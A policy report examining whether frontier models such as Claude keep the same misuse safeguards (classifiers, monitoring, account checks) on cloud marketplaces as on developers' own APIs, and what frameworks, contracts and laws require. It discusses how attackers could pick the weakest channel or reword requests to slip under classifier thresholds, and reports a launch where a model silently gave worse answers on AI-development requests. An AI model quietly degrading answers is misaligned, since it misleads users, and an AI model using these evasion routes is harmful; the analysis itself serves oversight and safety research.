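# Do Frontier AI Models Carry the Same Safeguards on Cloud Marketplaces as on Their Developers' Own APIs?

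## How a frontier model and its safeguards reach a cloud customer

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI, Google and xAI sell access to theirs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a request over the internet and receive the model's answer. The API that a developer runs itself is its first-party API. Many companies prefer to buy the same models from their cloud provider, where they already have a contract, a bill and access controls. In this report, a channel is a route from a customer to a model.

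Developers also try to stop people from using these models to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Some of that protection is trained into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it is present on every channel. The rest comes from separate software and human work, which are present on a channel only if somebody sets them up there. Having the same safeguards on every channel is called parity, and a customer cannot infer it from the model's name.

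### The cloud services and their names

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock accepts requests at two addresses, or endpoints, called bedrock-mantle and bedrock-runtime, which offer different lists of models.

*Foundry Gets New Name, Anthropic Models* (DeMichillie, 2026) traces Microsoft's service from Azure AI Studio in November 2023 to Azure AI Foundry a year later and Microsoft Foundry in November 2025. The service includes Azure OpenAI, which sells OpenAI's models. Google's service was called Vertex AI until April 22, 2026, when *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026) announced its successor. Many people still say Vertex AI, and the software package for calling Claude there still has "vertex" in its name.

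### One request, three routes

Suppose that a drug company's software asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a question about a virus.

On the first-party API, Anthropic itself checks the account, passes the request through its classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that scan requests or answers and can block them), runs Fable 5 and returns the answer. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once and adding instructions to an ongoing conversation that looks suspicious. Anthropic can change any of this without asking another company. It also handles the traffic directly, within the limits of its data storage agreements.

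The company could instead buy Claude Platform on AWS. The software signs its request with AWS credentials. An AWS gateway checks them, obtains a short-lived identity token and forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles authentication, access control and billing, while Anthropic operates the service and sets the rate limits. Anthropic runs the model on AWS infrastructure for customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026, and may run it elsewhere for older ones. Anthropic controls the safeguards in both cases.

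Anthropic and AWS differ slightly on who processes the data on this route. Anthropic says it is the processor of prompts and answers, while AWS processes billing and identity metadata. An AWS comparison page simply lists both companies as data processors. The two accounts are compatible if AWS's entry refers to the metadata.

Claude in Amazon Bedrock looks similar to a buyer, but AWS runs the model on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic personnel have no access to it. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer's models, which the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore cannot install or adjust a classifier on Bedrock by itself. It has to supply the change, and AWS has to deploy it.

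Anthropic keeps some influence through the terms on which it supplies its models. Bedrock customers can request up to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that higher limits need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has also made human review a condition of access to Fable 5. AWS, rather than Anthropic, carries out that review and so sees the drug company's question.

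That division of work is recent. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that customers had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now labels that setting "legacy" and says that Bedrock does not share content with model providers, so access to the same model's traffic changed within months.

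A cloud's brand therefore doesn't reliably show who operates the service. Microsoft Foundry offers Claude "hosted on Azure" or "hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates. Even when the model runs on Azure, Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. Google Cloud sells one arrangement managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic. In terms of who controls the safeguards, "Claude on Azure" is closer to Claude Platform on AWS than to Bedrock.

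### Which protections travel with the weights

The clearest evidence that classifiers are separate from the model comes from the launch notice for Fable 5. There AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of customers may use, as "the same model without those safety classifiers". One underlying model can thus run with the classifiers or without them. Other layers of protection are also separate from the weights:

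| Layer | What it does | In the weights? | What a new channel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model itself decline harmful requests | Yes | The same weights |
| Input and output classifiers | Scan requests or answers and can block them | No | An operator to install, run and update them |
| Response steering | Adds cautionary instructions when a classifier detects likely misuse | No | A classifier and software that can alter the instructions |
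| Fallback | Sends a blocked request to a less capable model | No | A server feature, or code written by the customer |
| Offline monitoring | Searches past traffic for patterns of misuse | No | Stored data and someone to act on the findings |
| Account checks | Establish who the customer is and remove abusers | No | A sign-up process and an enforcement team |
| Configurable content filter | Applies the cloud's own categories and thresholds | No | A cloud that offers it and a customer who sets it |

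Refusal training carries over to a cloud only if the cloud serves the same weights, because a different snapshot or a compressed copy of the model could behave differently. If the weights are the same, the model has the same trained tendency to refuse wherever it runs, including on machines the developer cannot access. Clever wording can still sometimes get around this tendency, which is a large part of the reason for adding classifiers.

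Fallback is an example of a feature that some channels lack. Anthropic lists the server-side version as unsupported on bedrock-mantle, on Foundry and, in its *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, on Google's version of the service. Customers on those channels have to build fallback into their own software. Anthropic does not list it as missing from Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic also operates Claude on Foundry, so a channel run by the developer can still lack parts of the first-party system. The gap probably has little effect on safety, because a blocked request stays blocked and the user gets a refusal where another channel would have supplied a weaker model's answer.

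Monitoring is harder to reproduce because it depends on data. Anthropic's 2025 account describes hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes each interaction and then examines the summaries together for signs of trouble across an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. A company can connect only the activity it can see, so if an attacker does half of a job on Anthropic's first-party API and half on Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS has the whole pattern unless they exchange warnings.

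Anthropic says it designed these enterprise safeguards to work the same way on its own service and on the three big clouds. That statement, made before the general rollout, describes the design and does not show how well the monitoring performs on any of these services.

AWS and Anthropic also handle account enforcement separately, so a ban by one does not automatically close an account with the other. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may use automated systems to look for violations of its own rules or the model developer's, email the customer to ask for an explanation, and suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock. Anthropic has its own process for warning and removing accounts.

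### Four senses of parity

"The same safeguards" can mean four different things.

The simplest question is whether the channel has the safeguard at all. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page in the Bedrock documentation, says that the model includes blocking classifiers for cybersecurity and biology content that has both legitimate and harmful uses. When a classifier blocks a request, Bedrock returns a response marked as a refusal. This is good evidence that Bedrock has such classifiers, but it doesn't show whether they are as strict or as accurate as those on the Claude API.

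Parity of settings concerns that strictness. AWS advertises "configurable content safeguards" on Bedrock, so two customers can have the same filter and run it differently. Imagine that both use the same version of a filter that gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1. If a request scores 0.6, the filter blocks it for a customer whose threshold is 0.5 but lets it through for one whose threshold is 0.8. These cloud filters run in addition to Anthropic's classifiers, and loosening a cloud filter does not loosen the classifiers.

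Channels can also differ in the model and classifier versions they run. Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it serves, and Anthropic notes that these can differ from its own. Anthropic's list for Vertex AI still includes Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, all marked as deprecated, while its lists for Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry include none of them. A Vertex AI customer can therefore choose a model with older refusal training that those other channels no longer offer. Differences between classifiers are harder to spot because a model ID such as claude-opus-5-5 doesn't include the classifier version. Two channels could offer the same ID while one of them runs an older classifier.

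The safeguards' measured effect matters most for safety, and establishing it takes a test. A tester would send the same harmful and harmless requests through each channel and compare how many of each kind the channels block. The harmless requests are necessary because a service could stop every attack by refusing everything. AWS warns that refusal rates on Fable 5 are "materially higher than on previous Claude models", but it gives no figure and compares models rather than channels.

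A safeguard's effect can differ between services even when its presence, settings and version all match. For example, the same classifier would miss more on a service that passes it only the latest message than on one that passes it the whole conversation. Different safeguards can also have the same effect. To find child sexual abuse images, Anthropic compares uploads with a database of known images on its first-party products, while Bedrock runs AWS's own automated detection. The two systems might catch the same share of images, but documentation alone cannot show whether they do.

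### Why an average can mislead

The following figures are an illustration, and no one has measured them on real services. Suppose that a model is available on three channels. Two of them together carry 90 percent of the traffic and each blocks 99 percent of harmful requests. The third carries the remaining 10 percent and blocks 80 percent. Weighted by traffic, the average is:

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 80% = 97.1%

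If harmful requests are spread across the channels in the same way as other traffic, a developer could truthfully report that it blocks about 97 percent of them. But an attacker who can choose a channel will take the third one, where 20 percent of harmful requests get through, compared with 1 percent on either of the others. Even when attackers don't choose, the third channel carries a tenth of the traffic but accounts for more than two thirds of the failures (2.0 of the 2.9 percentage points that get through).

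Repeated attempts widen the gap between channels. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 89 percent on the weak channel (1 − 0.80¹⁰) and just under 10 percent on a strong one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one wording will often catch the next, and an operator may close the account before the tenth try. Still, the average across channels is the wrong measure of protection against someone who can choose the weakest one.

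If half of all harmful requests came from people who could freely choose a channel, and all of them chose the weak one, the overall block rate would be about 88.6 percent. The real share depends on several obstacles that limit this choice.

Account checks are the most obvious safeguard. To join Claude Platform on AWS, a customer must give an organisation name, a country and an intended use. Bedrock sets access criteria for each Claude model, and Mythos 5 requires verification. Fable 5, however, is open to all Bedrock customers, so its access rules would stop few people who can open an AWS account. The models on offer also matter, because a poorly protected channel is less attractive for misuse if it has only weaker models.

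Price and quotas probably deter less. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed service, keeping a request within a chosen region adds 10 percent to the price, which is little money for someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. Claude Platform on AWS starts new customers on a tier with a monthly spending cap, and Bedrock's default quota is 2 million input tokens a minute. Such limits can constrain a large automated campaign but do little to prevent misuse in a short conversation. Replacing accounts as operators close them may be the greater expense.

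Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A thief with a stolen key doesn't have to pass the account checks, because the real customer already has. But the thief can use only the channels that the customer has paid for, so the safeguards the thief meets depend on which provider the customer chose.

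## What safety frameworks, contracts and laws require on each channel

Published safety rules mostly make the developer responsible for a model's safeguards, and that responsibility continues when the developer sells the model through a cloud. A 2025 Anthropic policy contained the most explicit rule for models running on another company's servers, but Anthropic has since removed that rule. The main laws in Europe, California and New York also cover sales through a cloud, but none requires the same safeguards on every channel.

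### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, it required predefined sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, once a model reached a given level of capability. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights and a deployment standard to protect against misuse by customers. One trigger for ASL-3 is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

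Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

Under the deployment standard, Anthropic must assess whether the safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, using seven criteria. It must map how someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and use red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It must promptly fix new jailbreaks (ways of wording requests that get around the safeguards), monitor the system's performance, and set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.

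The seventh criterion requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the other six "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The partner's safeguards may differ from Anthropic's, as long as the result is adequate on each channel.

Anthropic's account of how it met this criterion goes further, listing "real-time classifier guards consistent across environments" and uniform access controls. Offline monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks also cover all environments, with "some technical implementation differences" that Anthropic does not describe. The document names no cloud platform, although Bedrock and Vertex AI are the obvious candidates.

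Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifiers. It must already have a relationship with the organisation, and it checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. The exemptions are targeted, monitoring continues, and Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. Since the access controls are uniform across channels, the same vetting should apply to customers who use the models through a cloud marketplace.

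The evidence for consistency isn't public. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states only that the company has documented its compliance for third-party environments internally and is keeping the documents confidential. Anthropic also commits to keep testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across "product surfaces" and to have its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing its Responsible Scaling Policy, review any new surface before a model is deployed on it. The report gives no results from the consistency tests. It does give some block rates, such as 98.3 percent on a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, but these come from classifiers that were candidates for release, and the report doesn't break them down by channel.

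The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted the duty to document compliance in third-party environments. It objected that Anthropic describes its ASL-3 deployment measures as high-level outcomes, without protocols that anyone could act on or measure. The objection seems right for the third-party criterion, since outsiders have only a one-line claim of consistency, which they can't check.

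Repairing safeguards quickly is probably the hardest criterion to meet equally on every channel. Anthropic reports that it can build a classifier for a new jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, but that deploying it sometimes takes days. On Bedrock, AWS has to deploy the classifier.

A delay there could matter a lot. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a dangerous field) would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Suppose, for illustration, that such a jailbreak appears every 20 days and Anthropic blocks it on its own API within two days, or one day in ten. If a cloud needs three more days to install the fix, the jailbreak works there on five days in 20, or one in four.

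Anthropic also wrote that it would regard an outage of its output classifiers that let harmful answers through as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available. By that reasoning, a channel that never had the classifiers would be in a permanent outage. The 2025 standard therefore made omitting them on a cloud hard to justify, although it did not require identical safeguards.

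### How the 2026 rewrite changed the wording

Anthropic's October 2024 description of its ASL-3 plans, still on the policy's update page, lists "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the subjects for ongoing research (Anthropic, 2026). Seven months later, Anthropic reported classifiers that were consistent across environments.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it omits the earlier criterion on third-party environments.

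The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. In it, the company says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. This includes using classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For the industry as a whole, the policy makes a matching recommendation that developers make a strong argument that "product surfaces" or stolen weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

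The policy doesn't define "product surface." In 2025 Anthropic used the phrase for any new place where it might deploy a model, which would naturally include a cloud marketplace. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, to cover only Anthropic's own products.

The old duty arguably survives, because Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections and says they included consistent classifiers across environments. But the policy allows the specifics to change, and Anthropic explains in an appendix that it now finds fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. A cloud deployment with different safeguards could satisfy the current text if Anthropic judged it equally robust.

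Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly deployed models, describe the safeguards on each and discuss how well they work. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it has described. A serious gap in safeguards on a cloud marketplace ought to be reported, although the policy does not require Anthropic to report on each channel separately.

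The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This is the closest the current text comes to addressing the agreements with AWS and Google, and it does not specify what they must contain.

### OpenAI, Google and the clouds' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a tracked category, such as biology and chemistry. A significant change in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model, can require a new assessment. Adding a cloud marketplace might count as such a change, but it isn't one of the framework's examples.

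The Future of Life Institute observed that OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards. OpenAI has therefore committed to a level of risk rather than specific safeguards, and it could meet that commitment with different classifiers on different channels.

OpenAI may soon change this text. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework.

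In November OpenAI said it now monitors its models across "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). "Most" allows for exceptions, which could include particular customers or whole channels.

Google both develops and hosts the Gemini models it sells on Vertex AI, so it doesn't need another company's agreement to install a safeguard. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) ties Google's risk assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later launch of the same model on another channel would not be a first deployment, so the original assessment would have to account for that channel.

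The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026, and again addresses severe risks from model capabilities. frontierrisk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed stricter security against insiders and well-resourced attackers but called the new governance section thin. It added that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google can more easily keep safeguards the same on both channels because it owns both, but this doesn't help outsiders verify that they match.

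The cloud providers' own safety frameworks do little to cover models built by other companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Amazon and Microsoft among twelve developers with such policies. Amazon's central promise, not to deploy models above certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, applies to models Amazon develops, so it does not cover Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft's framework focuses on assessing Microsoft's own most advanced models, and it is less clear how far it applies to hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

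Google DeepMind describes its framework as a way to keep "our most advanced AI models" reliable, which would not normally include Claude on Vertex AI. Cloud providers have abuse rules that cover hosted models, such as AWS's rules for Bedrock. But these are terms of service, and AWS could relax them without breaking Amazon's public promise about frontier models.

### What Anthropic's contract terms add

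In June 2026, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that the company was not responsible for cloud platforms and that changes to them "may materially impact Customer’s use of the Services". The clause named Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI.

By July, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* applied the same disclaimer and warning to marketplaces in general. The terms still listed only Bedrock and Vertex AI as services that a cloud provider hosts and manages. Microsoft Foundry is not listed, which fits Anthropic's description of itself as the operator there.

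In its June terms, Anthropic stated that its technology on the two clouds gave it no access to a customer's content. The July terms added an exception for Covered Models, the Claude models with extra retention and review rules.

These terms do not conflict with the claim that classifiers are consistent across environments. The disclaimer limits Anthropic's liability to customers, for example if an AWS change breaks their software, whereas the safety commitments concern harm to the public. Anthropic can refuse liability for AWS's service and still require AWS to run Anthropic's classifiers as a condition of receiving the model.

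The disclaimer makes the commitment harder to enforce. These terms do not guarantee Bedrock customers the same classifiers as on the first-party API. If AWS were slow to install an update, a customer who complained to Anthropic would have to overcome the clause on cloud platforms. It is also unclear whether a classifier that Anthropic supplies and AWS runs is part of Anthropic's service or AWS's platform, and a dispute over a failed safeguard could depend on that.

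Customers would be unlikely to enforce safeguard requirements, because a missing biology classifier mostly endangers people who have no contract with Anthropic or the cloud provider, and customers may welcome fewer refusals. Anthropic's agreements with each cloud provider matter more, since they could set deadlines for updates and rules for sharing warnings. The companies have not published such provisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.

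### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose models. All three place their main duties on developers:

| Law | Who has the duty | What counts as release | Does sale through a cloud count? | Must safeguards match across channels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, which develops the model and markets it under its own name | Placing on the market: the first commercial supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU | Yes | No |
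| California's SB 53 | The developer that trained the model, with most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million | Deployment: making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar to California's definition | Yes, on the same reading | No |

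The EU defines placing a model on the market as its first supply. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give supply through a cloud computing service as one example. If a developer launches a model on its own API and adds Vertex AI a month later, the second launch is not a new placing on the market, but the provider's duties continue. For models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks on the largest scale, the provider must assess and reduce risks from the model's use as well as from its release.

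A cloud that only hosts another company's model does not normally become the model's provider under the Act. The Act's distributor category covers those who distribute AI systems, the finished products built on models, rather than models themselves. A cloud could take on a provider's duties if it substantially modified the model, for instance through extensive further training.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for mitigations throughout the model's life that withstand deliberate attack and account for how the developer releases and distributes the model. OpenAI signed the code in summer 2025, as CIO Dive reported.

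OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the EU code and SB 53, also says that the company takes a model's "release and distribution strategy" into account in its safeguards. A developer with five channels must therefore consider the risks of all five, but it may tailor its safeguards to each. For example, it could try to justify a looser classifier on a cloud with strict identity checks.

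The framework applies to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally" and does not mention any cloud platform. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the entity responsible under California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU. OpenAI thus accepts the developer's duties and makes no exception for models it sells through Microsoft or another cloud.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A large developer must then follow its framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The law does not require developers to promise equal safeguards on every channel, but if a developer made that promise in its framework, California could hold it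 to it.

Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy and sets out its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A lapse on Bedrock that violated only the RSP would therefore not automatically violate California law, although a misleading public statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That test would have applied to a badly protected cloud deployment as much as to any other. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

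If a developer ran a strong biology classifier on its own API and none on a cloud, it would probably breach EU law, because it would have left a serious risk from the model's use without adequate protection. In California, the outcome would depend largely on what the developer had promised in its framework. Neither law would prohibit the difference itself, and a developer that ran the same weak classifier on both channels could still be in breach.

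### Whether the duty should rest with the developer or be shared

Northwoods Sentinel's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a guide for companies that buy AI services, divides responsibility by technology layer. It holds Anthropic accountable for the model layer in every deployment, whoever runs the servers. That layer includes monitoring the model's outputs for abuse.

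It makes sense to put the duty on the developer because it has tested what the model can do and has usually built the classifiers, so it is best placed to judge whether a deployment is safe enough. A single responsible company also has a reason to look for the channel with the weakest safeguards. If several companies shared the duty loosely, each could assume that another was checking.

A developer may be unable to do what the rule requires. On Bedrock, AWS installs the classifiers and suspends accounts, so a rule that held only Anthropic responsible would give AWS little legal reason to do either quickly. A cloud provider can also notice when a customer who is refused by one developer's model switches to another developer's, which neither developer could see from its own traffic.

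Giving the developer direct access to all cloud traffic would solve part of this problem, but it would expose the data of customers who chose the cloud to keep that data from the developer. It would also duplicate work that the cloud may be able to do itself.

It would probably be better to keep the developer responsible for the overall result and give the cloud host legal duties for the tasks only it can perform. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 security measures already work somewhat like this. Anthropic set the standard for protecting the weights, and its partners had to maintain equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, audit logs and penetration tests. A comparable rule against misuse would set a deadline for installing new classifiers and require the host to tell the developer when an attack gets through.

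## What Anthropic and the clouds document about Claude's classifiers

The public contracts and laws do not guarantee that a cloud runs the same classifiers as the Claude API, but technical documentation provides some evidence of what the clouds run. AWS and Microsoft both confirm that Claude Fable 5 has blocking classifiers on their services, and Google refers to filters that come with Anthropic's models. None of the three states which version of a classifier it runs or how much harmful content gets past it.

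### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cybersecurity classifiers, which check the user's requests and the model's outputs during a conversation. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers in nearly the same terms.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks apply to everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connectors, which link Claude to other services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text somebody else wrote. For example, a lawyer who asks for a summary of a long case file might get a refusal because of one appendix on toxicology.

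According to Anthropic, Bedrock lacks some of those sources, including the company's file service, web search and connector for outside tools, so the customer's own software has to add such material to the request. A classifier on Bedrock can check that material only if AWS passes it the whole request, which seems likely, though neither company says so explicitly.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. In cybersecurity, the classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as requests to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and ambiguous ones, such as requests to search for vulnerabilities. The margin also covers requests that look benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

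The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous request normally gets a risk score of 0.7 out of 1, and an attacker rewords it to score 0.5. The reworded request would get past a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.4. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Anthropic also uses the margin to grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious, and at the end of June 2026 Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

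The classifiers can affect users who ask harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch, although it soon got a normal answer. According to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of sessions have no such switch.

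That average conceals large differences between subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent when the safeguards interfered with the test. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks that it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, the diverted share is:

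(22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

About one task in seven therefore went to the weaker model. A cloud customer in biology or security would quickly notice a smaller margin and would probably welcome it. The provider would not have to change its documentation, because the service would still have "blocking classifiers".

### What the classifiers block

Anthropic's help article lists four areas that the classifiers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cover: offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology (work with both legitimate and harmful applications), attempts to distill the model (train another model on Claude's answers or reasoning), and a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development.

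For developers, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives five categories, which appear as labels in the API's replies:

| Category | Examples | Charge if the block comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits, attack tools | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods; much of virology, toxicology and drug design | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
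| `frontier_llm` | Infrastructure for training large models, design of AI chips | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive. It charges only in the three categories where it measures few false positives, which implies that it blocks harmless cybersecurity work more often. These categories may change as Anthropic refines the classifiers.

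The biology and offensive cybersecurity safeguards matter most for the public risks that safety frameworks address. The ban on extracting reasoning mainly protects Anthropic's product. The safeguard on frontier AI development is a mixed case because the API documentation ties it to commercial terms that restrict building competing models, while the system card (the safety document published with the model) links it to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

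At launch, that last safeguard made Fable 5 give worse answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, though Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. After a day of criticism, Anthropic replaced the silent behaviour with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's apology for having made "the wrong tradeoff".

### A blocked request, step by step

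Suppose that a security firm's software asks Fable 5 to write an exploit. A classifier flags the request before the model has written anything.

A refused request returns HTTP 200, the status code for success. The reply's `stop_reason` field has the value "refusal", and its answer field is empty. A third field, `stop_details`, contains a category, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic leaves the category blank when a refusal doesn't fit a named one. In Anthropic's sample reply, the request used 412 input tokens and the answer used none.

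A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. The customer still pays for the text already produced, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Refusals don't count as errors, so a company that monitors only its error rate will miss them. In batch requests, too, the system marks a refused item as "succeeded".

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from two other ways a request can fail. Input that fails a validation or copyright check returns an error code in the 400s. When the model declines because of its refusal training, the reply is ordinary text, not marked as a refusal. Anyone comparing channels has to count these outcomes separately, because the model would still decline many dangerous requests on a cloud with no classifier. A tester who recorded only whether a harmful answer came back could fail to notice that the classifier was absent.

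The reply format is the same on several channels. AWS documents the HTTP 200 response and the "refusal" value for Bedrock, and Microsoft documents them for Foundry. Anthropic's availability list for streaming refusals includes all models on both Bedrock endpoints, Claude Platform on AWS, both Google Cloud offerings and Foundry. These similarities suggest that one classifier system, or close copies of it, produces the refusals on all these channels. But the list only covers a type of reply that developers must handle, and a service could support that reply while running fewer classifiers.

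### What "follow the model" covers

Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes the company's broadest statement about the clouds: its special policies for certain Claude models apply on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as on Anthropic's own services. "These policies follow the model," Anthropic writes. A Covered Model is a Claude model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic gave the label to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on August 31, and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

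These policies cover keeping data for at least 30 days, reviewing it automatically, securing it, and limiting who can use the Mythos models. They do not include a commitment to identical classifiers. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) similarly lists "data retention, safety review, and access policies" that apply wherever Anthropic offers the models.

Real-time classifiers come up only in a passage about customers who temporarily have zero data retention. Anthropic says that for them the classifiers "continue to apply to all traffic". The passage covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and mentions customers whom a cloud provider will contact, so it most naturally includes the clouds. On that reading, Anthropic states that classifiers are present on every channel, but not whether their thresholds or versions match.

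A model can also have classifiers without being a Covered Model. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't a Covered Model, but Anthropic names it, along with Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among the models whose classifiers can decline a request. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do, so Opus 5.5 may answer a request that Fable 5.2 refuses on the same channel, even when the safeguards are working as intended.

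### What each cloud confirms

AWS is the most specific of the three cloud companies, naming cybersecurity and biology for Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists "life sciences" instead of biology, which might reflect a broader classifier or just a change of words. Neither description mentions distillation or frontier AI development.

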